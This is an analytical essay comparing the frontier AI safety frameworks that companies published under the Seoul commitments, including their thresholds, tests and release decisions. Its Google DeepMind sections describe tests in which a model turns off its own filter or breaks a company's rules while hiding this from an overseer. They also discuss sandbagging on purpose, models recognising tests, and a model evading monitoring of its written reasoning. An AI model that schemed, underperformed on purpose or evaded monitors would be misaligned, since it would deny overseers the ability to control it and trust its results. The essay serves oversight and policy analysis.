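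In clause II, each company promises to set thresholds at which it would consider a model's severe risks intolerable unless adequately reduced. It must check whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close the model is to doing so. It should also explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate". A threshold can refer to a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The main restriction is in the definitions at the end of the text, where the signatories accept that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The text sets no minimum standard, so a company could choose a threshold that its models are unlikely to reach.

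Clause III requires a company to explain how it will choose its safeguards. Under clause IV, if a model reaches the risk threshold, the company may continue to develop and deploy it only if the company assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve this, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strongest promise in the text, and the words "as appropriate" don't qualify it. However, the company itself sets the threshold, estimates the remaining risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

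In the other clauses, companies promise to invest in better risk assessment (V), to assign people and resources to the commitments (VI), and to publish how they carry them out (VII), unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to its benefit to society. Clause VIII requires them to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in their assessments, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

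The commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, so a company whose models are well behind can argue that the commitments do not cover them. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish their reasons.

### Who signed and who published

Nine of the sixteen original signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, NAVER and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. The UK government added more organisations to its list on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from about then, lists three signatories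 outside the original sixteen: the chip maker NVIDIA and the Chinese developers 01.AI and Minimax.

METR's index lists eleven published policies, ten of them from the original sixteen companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, NAVER, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI still called its framework a beta, and xAI had published a draft dated 10 February, the day the summit opened, with some of the thresholds left blank. The eleventh policy came from Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programmers. Of the other six original companies, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing that METR counted.

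Ten months later, in December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, and NVIDIA was the only new one. The six other signatories that had no framework at the time of the summit were still missing from the list, as were IBM and Samsung. Some may have published one since, but they had missed the deadline by most of a year, and the commitments contain no penalty for missing it.

### Five designs

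The commitments don't prescribe a test or a passing score, and the companies that published frameworks made very different choices. The table gives the latest rules of four companies and the basic design of Magic's framework.

| Company | What starts the testing | What the company measures | Bar | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | A score on a public coding benchmark | Coding ability | A set score | Tests for dangerous abilities |
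| NAVER (July 2026) | The planning and launch of an AI service | Impact on users, society and the AI service ecosystem | High or low impact, by judgement | For the riskiest services, an impact assessment before launch and further evaluation afterwards |
| Microsoft (February 2026) | A model that frontier AI laws cover, or heavy fine-tuning | General abilities, then dangerous ones | Signs of frontier ability, then "high" or "critical" risk | More safeguards before release, or a pause |
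| Meta (April 2026) | A model likely to set a new level of dangerous ability, or one trained with at least 10^26 operations | Contribution to specific threat scenarios | A "substantial" contribution, with some example scores | No release until safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" |
| xAI (June 2026) | A yearly date, an updated model, a serious incident or a change in risk | Abilities, tendencies and resistance to misuse | "Acceptable" risk; until June 2026 also two numerical pass marks | Development and release only if the risk is acceptable |

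### A public score as the trigger

Magic's *AGI Readiness Policy* sets a score on a public coding benchmark at which tests for dangerous abilities must begin. Below that score, the company can assume that its models are too weak to need these tests. This saves a small company a lot of work, since uplift trials and expert red-teaming would reveal little about a model far behind those already on the market. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies in this position, follows a similar principle. A company runs low-cost evaluations while its models are substantially behind the most capable models or any hazardous ones, and moves to more thorough tests and specific safeguards when they no longer are.

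Anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark on it, so outsiders can check a company's results. If Magic released a model and outsiders found that it scored above the threshold, Magic would have to show that it had done the further tests, and couldn't easily argue that the model was still harmless. This check is weaker for an unreleased model, because outsiders have to rely on the score the company reports.

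Coding ability, though, is only a proxy for the dangers the framework is supposed to detect. It is a reasonable proxy for cyber attacks and automated AI research, which consist largely of writing and running code, but a poor one for biological risks. A model trained heavily on virology papers and lightly on code could give dangerous advice without reaching the coding threshold. Magic is unlikely to build such a model because it sells tools for programmers, so the design suits Magic better than it would suit a company with a general chatbot.

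Public benchmarks also become less reliable over time, because their questions and answers spread across the internet and end up in training data, which raises scores without a matching gain in ability. This error is fairly harmless when the benchmark is a trigger for testing, since it only makes the company test too early. It would be more serious if a low score on the same benchmark were the final evidence that a model is safe.

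### A calendar and a growth rule

NAVER's original rule was simpler. The company would test its most advanced systems every three months or after sixfold growth (NAVER, 2024). It reasoned that performance usually rises with size, so the amount of computing power can indicate how capable a system is. NAVER was mainly worried about people losing control of AI, which it described as the "severe disempowerment of the human species". It dealt with misuse separately, through a matrix based on what a system was for and how much protection it needed.

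The three-month deadline would nearly always have come before performance reached the sixfold growth threshold. To grow sixfold in under three months, performance would have to grow about 1,300-fold a year (6^4 = 1,296). Anthropic estimated, partly by guessing, that all sources of progress together produced only 35-fold growth a year. The growth rule would therefore have caught only sudden jumps, such as a switch to a much larger model.

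A testing deadline leaves little to interpret. Anthropic could report in 2024 that it had finished its tests three days late because its policy set a date. A policy that only required testing "as appropriate" would have given it no date to miss. But a deadline doesn't specify what to test or which results should cause concern, so a company could test on time every quarter for years, find that its models' abilities were steadily rising, and never be required to act.

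NAVER has since abandoned both triggers. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July, applies to services instead of individual models. NAVER gives three reasons: it now builds AI into many of its products, its services often combine several models, including other companies' models, and a South Korean law on AI took effect in January 2026. The Korean news outlet Edaily describes the change as a move from a single standard centred on performance to one that includes context.

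NAVER now assigns each service to one of two domains. The special domain covers uses that the law treats as high-impact, and everything else is general. NAVER then judges how much the service could affect people's lives, physical safety and economic interests, and whether it could subject them to unjust discrimination. A special-domain service with a high impact needs an assessment before launch and continued evaluation afterwards. For special-domain services with a low impact and general services with a high expected impact, NAVER sets up suitable safety measures in advance. For a narrow general service with a low impact, it relies mostly on fixing problems after launch.

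This makes sense for a company that assembles services from its own and other companies' models. The same model poses different risks in a shopping assistant and in a health service, and a quarterly test of each model separately would miss problems that arise only when two models work together. But the new framework sets no fixed testing interval and no level of dangerous ability, and it no longer mentions loss of control. NAVER uses its evaluations to decide whether a service meets its safety standards, but it does not state those standards. It published its reasons for the change, as the Seoul text requires, though it is hard to find a threshold for intolerable risk in the new framework. NAVER might answer that its models are not frontier AI as the Seoul commitments define it, which may well be true.

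### Cheap indicators before expensive tests

Microsoft begins with general benchmarks, as Magic does, but uses a wider range and repeats them. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft looks for "leading indicators" of danger in six areas: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. It treats these abilities as precursors of dangerous ones, though they are not dangerous in themselves.

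Microsoft runs these tests on any model that falls under the frontier AI laws of the European Union, California or New York. It runs them during and after pretraining, after later training, before deployment, and then at least every six months. This schedule is firmer than clause I of the Seoul text, which left testing during training to the company's judgement. It also gives Microsoft a chance to stop and add safeguards before the model is complete.

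Microsoft also tests a model, its own or another developer's, if it fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original amount is unknown, Microsoft assumes 10^25 operations, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10^24. This is very high, since teaching a model a specialised subject or training away its refusals usually takes far less. Fine-tuning below the threshold can still lead to a new in-depth assessment if it might affect a dangerous ability, but only if the model has already had one.

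If a model shows frontier abilities, Microsoft moves on to a deeper assessment, in which evaluators test directly for dangerous abilities. They must try to draw out these abilities, including by fine-tuning the model, with resources that match those of the attackers they have in mind. They must also record any doubts about their own methods. Microsoft then rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical. For weapons, the risk is high if the model meaningfully helps someone with, say, a science degree to make and deliver a known weapon. It is critical if the model makes this significantly easier for someone with little skill. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that lower its risk to medium or low. If Microsoft can't achieve that, it will pause development and deployment.

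The two stages let Microsoft spend its effort on the few models that need it. The company considers general benchmarks the most useful early indicator available, but plans to replace them with more direct tests of danger as those tests improve. To avoid outdated benchmarks, it uses only those on which the best models typically score below 70%.

The weak point is the step from the first stage to the second, because Microsoft does not publish the score at which a model counts as "demonstrating frontier capabilities". The 70% rule makes a lasting score difficult anyway, since Microsoft has to replace each benchmark once models become good at it. Replacing them keeps the benchmarks informative, but outsiders lack the fixed score that Magic's design gives them. Microsoft's descriptions of the four risk levels are similarly loose, and it argues that they need to remain flexible while the science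 is young.

Under those descriptions, a model can count as low-risk for weapons if it "does not respond" to questions about them. This confuses refusal with inability, although the fine-tuning in the deeper assessment should reveal the difference. Microsoft may also consider how much a model adds to the tools and open-weight models that people already have. That is reasonable for a single release, but the baseline rises whenever a competitor releases a dangerous tool or open-weight model. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covered weapons, cyber attacks and advanced autonomy. The 2026 version adds loss of control and harmful manipulation but doesn't define any risk levels for them.

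### Starting from the catastrophe

Meta published its first framework in February 2025 and replaced it in April 2026 with a more detailed one, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new framework together with a safety report on Meta's new model, Muse Spark. The framework starts from the outcomes Meta wants to prevent and works backwards. For each outcome, experts describe one or more threat scenarios, which are ways it could come about. They then identify the abilities a model would need to contribute to each scenario, and Meta tests for those. Meta argues that the outcomes will stay the same for longer than any particular model's abilities, so the framework should not go out of date as quickly.

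To be on Meta's list, an outcome must meet four criteria. Evaluators must be able to simulate a plausible path to it. Its effects must be catastrophic, and they must be immediate or impossible to undo. It must also be impossible to achieve at the same scale or cost without general-purpose AI. Meta uses other policies for harms that develop gradually. The list currently has three outcomes for cyber attacks and fraud, three for chemical and biological weapons, and two for loss of control.

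One of Meta's cyber scenarios is an attack on a company network with typical security, at much lower cost than would be possible without AI. Evaluators start with simple hacking exercises. The model gets ten attempts at each exercise, which involves either breaking into one weakly defended machine or solving a self-contained puzzle. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the exercises in every category, Meta rates the risk as "moderate or lower" and stops testing. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk as "high" and will not deploy the model until evaluators have tried it on harder tasks. The "high" rating becomes final if, for example, the model breaks through a realistic network of many machines from start to finish, without setting off any alarms, in at least one of ten attempts.

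The first bar is lower than it looks. A model that succeeded on only about 13% of attempts would solve 75% of the exercises within ten attempts, if the exercises were equally hard and the attempts independent (1 − 0.25^(1/10)). This makes it a sensitive first test, which suits Meta's aim of confirming the absence of risk. Elicitation also depends on the planned release. If Meta intends to publish a model's weights, evaluators must first train it further in the dangerous subject.

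An outcome is more relevant than a score on a general benchmark but much harder to test, because nobody can run the attack that Meta fears. Meta's experts therefore have to judge which scenarios could lead to the outcome, which abilities each scenario needs, and which tests measure those abilities. A mistake at any of these steps can make a good test result meaningless. Meta also withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios while it works out how to balance openness against security. This is sensible for biological weapons, but it means that outsiders can check the final score more easily than the reasoning that connects it to the outcome.

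Meta's example thresholds for safeguards are not very demanding. On a set of biology questions called BioTIER, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when people use typical methods of attack. A model could meet both thresholds while attacks worked on up to 60% of the dangerous questions. A single technique with that success rate would be a universal jailbreak if the answers were detailed and accurate, and this is the worst case that Anthropic designed its safeguards against. The figures are the clearest indication Meta has given of what it might accept, though it calls them illustrative, says it may raise them, and also requires strong evidence that a model's safeguards can withstand attack.

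Meta's new framework is stricter than the old one in some ways and more lenient in others. *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, AGORA's copy of the old framework, explicitly ties it to the Seoul commitments. Under the old framework, a model reached the higher risk levels mainly if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Now it generally reaches them if it would "substantially contribute" to one by being a material factor. A model that halved the time an expert group needed to make a weapon might not have counted before, because the group could have managed without it, but it probably would now.

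Meta has softened its responses to critical and high risks. According to its change log, the response to a critical risk used to be "Stop" and is now "Develop with Mitigations". For a high risk, it was "Do not release" and is now "Deploy with mitigations". Meta may continue only if tests show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough, so the change is compatible with clause IV of the Seoul text. The new response to critical risks is odd, though, since a model can be rated critical precisely because Meta cannot reduce the risk under its planned form of release. Presumably Meta would then choose another form, such as release to a few vetted customers. Still, employees no longer have a plain instruction to stop, and the discussion now starts from how to continue.

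### Numerical pass marks

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set the clearest thresholds, though it did not keep them. xAI (2025) published its draft on the first day of the Paris summit, with thresholds such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" next to the names of public benchmarks. The 15% example was for the Virology Capabilities Test, on which the best model of January 2025 scored 35.4%, according to the draft. If xAI meant 15% as a ceiling, a model as capable as that one could have met it only by refusing to answer.

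xAI (2025) promised quantitative thresholds, and the final version of its framework, from August 2025, allowed a model to be deployed only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark that compares how a model answers when asked neutrally and when pressured to lie. In a December revision, xAI (2025) kept this threshold and also required that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The company had written these questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and mixed them with harmless ones. It planned to add more thresholds later.

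Pass marks like these leave a company little room to argue. A model that answers 7% of the restricted questions has failed. But outsiders could run only MASK, the less relevant of the two tests, because the question set for the other was internal. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI. That seems broadly right, because a model can be honest when a user presses it to lie and still behave badly when it controls important systems. It is also hard to connect a pass mark that permits lying 49% of the time to any level of danger. In xAI's defence, a tendency to deceive would make loss of control worse, and the company acknowledged that realistic tests are difficult to build because a model may behave differently if it recognises them.

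Both thresholds measured Grok's behaviour rather than its ability. The December framework named four benchmarks of dangerous knowledge and skill, including the Virology Capabilities Test, but set no threshold for any of them. A new version of Grok could have become far more capable at virology without changing its result, as long as its filters still blocked restricted questions. The 1-in-20 threshold was also less protective than it sounds. If each rewording of a restricted question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 versions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20).

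In April 2026 xAI used its framework to assess a new model for dangerous abilities in weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Less than three months later it rewrote the framework. Since 30 June, xAI (2026) has committed to a full risk assessment at least once a year. It may also run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model, after a serious incident, or when it has reason to think the risk has materially changed. It will develop or release a model only if the risks are "acceptable", with a margin of safety. The new framework drops both pass marks without explaining why.

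The rewrite has some advantages. It covers harmful manipulation, which the December version did not, and xAI now considers expert red-teaming and the reliability of its tests before deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. A company that judges all the evidence together may notice a danger that it would miss by relying on two numbers. In December, xAI reported that independent tests had found its models less capable of cyber attacks than a human professional, and it relied on basic refusals to prevent misuse. By June, it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it listed filters and monitoring among its defences. However, xAI has not published the risk tiers it uses to decide what is acceptable, so an outsider can no longer tell which test result would stop a release of Grok.

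## Google DeepMind's early-warning tests

xAI used its test scores as pass marks for a release. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models, uses its scores mainly as early warnings. It published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the British government published the Seoul commitments, and has revised it three times since.

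### How the warning works

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. Its staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and set each level at the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. In 2025, for example, a model would reach the level for cyber assistance if it could cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more.

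Early-warning evaluations test how close a model is to a critical level. Google DeepMind sets alert levels below the critical levels, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on that model family. The margin depends on what the company calls approximate continuity, the assumption that abilities don't jump far between regular rounds of tests. The company also tests when it sees or expects exceptional progress, though it may only recognise a jump after it has happened.

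When a model reaches an alert level, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. Most plans consist of safeguards against misuse and theft. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) says the plan may instead include a new alert level if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also allows the company to change an alert level that a model has just reached. The framework doesn't require the company to publish the old and new levels.

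### Four versions in two years

The first version of the framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Version 2.0, of February 2025, replaced this schedule with regular tests at an unstated interval. Google DeepMind said it might test more often, or adjust the alert levels, if fast progress made its safety margin too small. Version 2.0 also dropped autonomy as a separate danger and added deceptive alignment, the risk that a model secretly works against human control.

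Version 3.0, released in September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the risks the framework covers. In the announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) described a fuller assessment that starts from the early-warning tests and ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable, which made the test result one input to a wider judgement.

Version 3.1, of April 2026, ties testing to releases. Google DeepMind must fully assess a new frontier model before first making it available outside the company, except in low-risk cases such as access for a few trusted testers. For later versions of the same model, staff first run a simpler check, using general benchmarks and details such as the model's size. They repeat the full assessment only if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier reasons for accepting its risk. The company can therefore no longer release a new frontier model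 to the public untested between two scheduled rounds of tests. For updates, though, the company itself judges whether the model has changed enough to need another full assessment.

If a model has reached a critical level for misuse, Google DeepMind may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted a safety case. Further training and internal use can continue without the safeguards against misuse, as long as the company considers the weights secure enough. The company may also consider whether other public models are similarly capable and poorly protected, so its standard for release can shift as other models come out, as Microsoft's can. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk judged the revision an improvement overall but criticised the thin section on governance and the reliance on internal judgement. The criticism seems fair, since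 the framework doesn't identify who makes the final decision, while Anthropic's policy names the two officers responsible.

The thresholds have also become vaguer. The cyber level no longer mentions a tenfold reduction in cost, and now requires enough help with attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". One level for AI research used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, and now refers only to substantial acceleration from historical rates. In 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that it set alert levels "significantly below" the critical levels, but the glossary of version 3.1 describes them as "marginally earlier". This may only be careless drafting, but if it reflects a change in practice, the company will have less time to respond to an alert.

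Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which are for significant but not severe harm. One covers weapons and another covers stealth and situational awareness. The second has almost the same wording as a critical level from 2025, and a model reaches it when the company can't rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. Such a model now needs periodic risk assessments, which also cover risky uses inside Google, but it no longer needs a safety case. The framework defines alert levels only for critical levels, so Google doesn't promise an early warning for this one.

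### The cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind ran its full set of tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model was much more capable than Gemini 2.0 Pro. For cyber attacks, it used two sets of hacking challenges. The older set helps rule out full automation, which was then a separate critical level. It can't rule out the level for assistance, because a model that fails at a whole attack might still speed up a human attacker's work on parts of it.

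The company therefore assembled a second set from an outside supplier's 48 challenges. Its researchers studied real attacks and identified four skills that attackers need: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. The new challenges test these skills. In both sets, easy challenges are at the level of a college student, medium ones at that of a graduate student and hard ones at that of an experienced security professional.

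| Challenges solved by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older set, for full automation | 74 of 76 | 11 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Key skills, for assistance | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 |

The older set had become almost useless for measuring progress because the easy and medium challenges were too easy and the hard ones too difficult. The hard challenges in the new set were more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved half of them, a result Google DeepMind called surprisingly high, and the model reached the alert level for cyber assistance. The company's report did not give the alert score, so outsiders can't tell whether the model barely reached it or far exceeded it.

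Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the critical level because it struggled with many of the hard challenges, which are the most realistic. Some arithmetic supports this conclusion. If a model removes a share *s* of the cost of an attack and leaves the rest unchanged, the total cost falls by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), so a tenfold reduction requires removing 90% of the cost. If the hard challenges represented equal shares of the cost and the model did half of them for free, the cost of an attack would only halve. But the costs are probably uneven, and if one rare skill accounts for most of them, a model with that skill could reach the critical level while failing most of the challenges.

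Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparent jump in ability over earlier models may have come from extra attempts. It had 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge, while the other models had 10 to 30, and a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts, 79% in 30 and 92% in 50 (1 − 0.95^*n*).

Google DeepMind responded by testing cyber abilities more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, because it thought model revisions in the next few months could reach the critical level. No model reached that level in the additional tests. *Gemini 2.5* gives no scores for those tests, and its only example of the accelerated safeguards is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the alert led to a response plan, but they can't tell how much the plan reduced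 the risk.

Outside testers also found Gemini 2.5 Pro capable at cyber tasks and much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. They worked in simulated company networks with realistic weaknesses and chose their own methods. Google DeepMind paid them and let them turn off the safety filters, but gave them no access to the model's inner workings. They tested an early version from May, not the final one.

### The alerts that did not go off

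The company reported no alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the critical level if it would substantially increase the ability of people with few resources to cause mass casualties. The company used multiple-choice questions to test for knowledge that such people would need. It also asked open questions about individual steps towards a weapon, and experts graded the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored significantly higher than all its predecessors on every multiple-choice benchmark for which the company published results, and some of its answers to the open questions were precise and potentially usable.

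Google DeepMind nevertheless ruled out the critical level because the model did not "consistently or completely" help with the most difficult steps. That is a high standard for a model to meet. Someone who gets useful help with a difficult step only some of the time may still be considerably more dangerous than someone who gets none, particularly if they can recognise a good answer. The company published no numerical alert score here either, so the conclusion rests mostly on the graders' judgement.

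Google DeepMind had no open-ended internal test for chemical weapons and relied on outside testers. Specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics acted as attackers, used the model to write a plan, and had the plan graded for scientific and practical feasibility. They found much of the information accurate but the steps too general for an attacker to follow. A separate group reached a similar conclusion about radiological and nuclear risks.

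To test AI research ability, Google DeepMind used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a public set of engineering problems. It left out the other two because they need internet access. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best attempts scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions, and beat them on two tasks. The model still stayed below the alert level, which the company had set above human performance. The company reasoned that the tasks take a human about eight hours and need little background knowledge, so AI models should match humans on them long before they can do a researcher's whole job. This is plausible, but it means the alert level depends on a forecast about work that the tests don't cover. The company had no dedicated test for whether a model was accelerating AI progress, and inferred from the same results that Gemini 2.5 Pro "likely" was not.

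### The late publication

The public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for about three months before Google DeepMind published these results. The company launched the model in late March 2025 without a safety report. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises Google had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

A week later the company published Google DeepMind's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). It promised in the card to publish a detailed technical report once the model family was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous-capability tests at regular intervals, with one "coming soon". A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the card's information about safety tests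 "meager".

Google defends the delay by distinguishing a preview from a finished product. The Seoul text partly supports this defence because it sets no deadline for publishing a particular model's results. But an attacker can use a public preview just as easily as a finished product, so calling a model a preview is a poor reason for delay. Google didn't disclose when the model first reached the cyber alert level. If the March version already had, people outside Google went three months without knowing it, but if only a later version did, the delay mattered much less.

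The rule in version 3.1 would require an assessment before a public preview like the one in March 2025, but it does not set a date for publishing the results. The framework's disclosure section mainly concerns governments. Google DeepMind aims to share information with them if a model at a critical level poses a material risk to public safety that safeguards have not reduced.

### Arguing that a model cannot scheme

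Once tests have shown that a model lacks an ability, a company can use the results as premises in a safety case. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They wanted to show that a model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Their argument runs roughly like this:

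1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs situational awareness, the ability to work out and use the details of its own setting. It also needs stealth, the ability to get around human oversight.
2. A model that had enough of both would succeed at a set of simpler tasks that test them separately.
3. The model fails those tasks, even when evaluators try to bring out its full ability.
4. It therefore almost certainly can't cause severe harm by scheming.

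There are eleven tasks for situational awareness and five for stealth. Many of the situational awareness tasks test whether a model realises that it can remove a restriction on itself. For example, it might need to turn off a filter for swear words before it can write an angry email. In one of the stealth tasks, the model has to resolve as many customer support requests as possible. It can resolve more by breaking the company's rules, but it must not let an overseer catch it.

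Gemini 2.5 Pro had 50 attempts at each task. Google DeepMind counted two of the eleven situational awareness tasks and two of the five stealth tasks as solved. The model failed every attempt at eight of the situational awareness tasks. Its highest success rate on the others was 42%, on a task where it had to change a configuration file to give itself access to more tools. It succeeded in about 44% of its attempts at one stealth task and 35% at another, similar to human performance.

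The case therefore rests mainly on situational awareness. This is logically sound, because if a schemer needs both abilities, it is enough to show that the model lacks one. But the argument then depends on eleven tasks, and the model had some success on three of them. Google DeepMind counted only two as solved, using a stricter standard than in its cyber tests, where one success was enough. The looser standard would have been more cautious here, because the claim is that the model lacks an ability.

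By the same calculation as for 60 attempts, a model with a success rate of almost 6% could still have failed all 50 times, and a widely used model gets far more than 50 opportunities. But a scheming model that fails may get caught, so it can't simply keep trying as someone attacking a practice network can.

The first premise is probably the weakest. A model that quietly put flaws into the code it writes might do great damage without changing its own configuration. It would also need little stealth if nobody checked the code. The premise is more convincing for elaborate schemes, such as a model copying its weights to an outside server, than for sabotage during ordinary work.

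The third premise assumes that the model was trying to pass. A schemer would have a reason to fail these tests on purpose, and nobody could distinguish that from inability from the score alone. Arguing that the model has too little situational awareness to recognise a test would be circular, since the evidence for its lack of awareness comes from the same tests. The transcripts are better evidence. Google DeepMind reported that the model often failed to reason through its situation or find a credible strategy, and sometimes struggled to plan. It would be hard, though not impossible, for a model to fake such confusion throughout its reasoning.

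For Gemini 2.5 Pro, these objections probably don't overturn the conclusion. The model did poorly on the tasks, and outside testers who gave it goals requiring deception or sabotage also judged it incapable of catastrophic harm. But evaluators ran the stealth and awareness tests on the March preview, while the company's conclusion covered versions up to June. An argument that a model is incapable of serious harm needs new tests whenever the model improves, and at some point the tests will no longer support it.

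### Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, again reached the alert level for cyber attacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. The first alert, eight months earlier, warned that a model might reach the critical level within a few months. That warning wasn't necessarily wrong, but an alert that is still in effect after eight months no longer shows how soon a model might reach the critical level.

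Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon, a much more capable model, on 30 September 2026. In the executive summary of the model's safety report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google DeepMind says it "cannot rule out" that the model without safeguards is approaching the critical levels for cyber attacks and, because of its knowledge of biology, for weapons. It also cannot rule out that Argon is approaching the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

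The wording doesn't make clear how serious these findings are. The framework requires a safety case only once a model reaches a critical level, not while it is approaching one. It also has no equivalent of the rule that required Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 when the evidence was inconclusive. Google DeepMind added safeguards for Argon anyway, so the lack of such a rule may have made little difference this time.

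Google's safeguards against misuse of the model include classifiers, monitoring of its written reasoning, and action against accounts that show signs of misuse. Google also restricted the first release to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme before extending access to paying customers, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reported that these defenders and Google's own teams get a version without the cyber restrictions. Preventing misuse of that version depends on which partners Google chooses and how it controls their access.

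The argument that a model cannot scheme is much harder to make for Argon. It requires the model to clearly lack the necessary abilities, and Google DeepMind can't claim this if it can't rule out that Argon is close to the tracked level. thezvi also reports that Argon recognises tests far more often than earlier Gemini models, so a failed test is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability. In October, agents tried to break into Epoch AI's website. A testing firm said they were running on Argon, but Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* notes that Epoch has not verified this.

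Google DeepMind now relies more on catching a model that misbehaves. It has built a system that monitors the actions and written reasoning of its AI agents and alerts a response team. The company considers the reasoning one of its most useful sources of evidence, and avoids training the model directly against the monitors because that could teach it to hide its intentions. But according to thezvi, Argon can often evade this kind of monitoring when it has a reason to, though it then performs worse on difficult tasks. This drop in performance is now an important part of the argument for safety, because a model that has to reason in writing to do something difficult is easier to catch. However, easier forms of sabotage might not require written reasoning.

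Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also contains broader assessments of loss of control, the model's alignment, and AI research inside the company. Google DeepMind found that AI was automating some parts of this research but not significantly accelerating it from end to end. Unlike a benchmark, this assessment directly examines what the critical level is about, and it depends on records that only Google has. thezvi considers the leading developers' decisions reasonable so far, but warns that such broad assessments work only in a company that follows the spirit of its rules.

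## OpenAI's High and Critical levels, up to GPT-6 Astra

Google DeepMind could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching its critical level for cyber attacks. A few weeks earlier, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level of cyber ability in its own safety framework. It began to release the model two days later. Whether the framework allows that release depends on rules that OpenAI first wrote in December 2023 and largely replaced in April 2025.

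### The scorecard of 2023

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its Preparedness Framework a beta. It covered cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research unaided. OpenAI would rate every model as low, medium, high, or critical in each area and keep the ratings on a scorecard.

Each area had two ratings. The pre-mitigation rating was for the model without safeguards, including versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question, and it determined how well OpenAI had to protect the weights. For the post-mitigation rating, evaluators repeated the tests with the safeguards in place. OpenAI could deploy a model only if the post-mitigation rating was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

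Repeating the same tests was a poor way to measure safeguards because, as the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, such tests don't show whether safeguards withstand people who try to get around them. A model's risk rating could have dropped from critical to medium even if no one had seriously attacked its filters.

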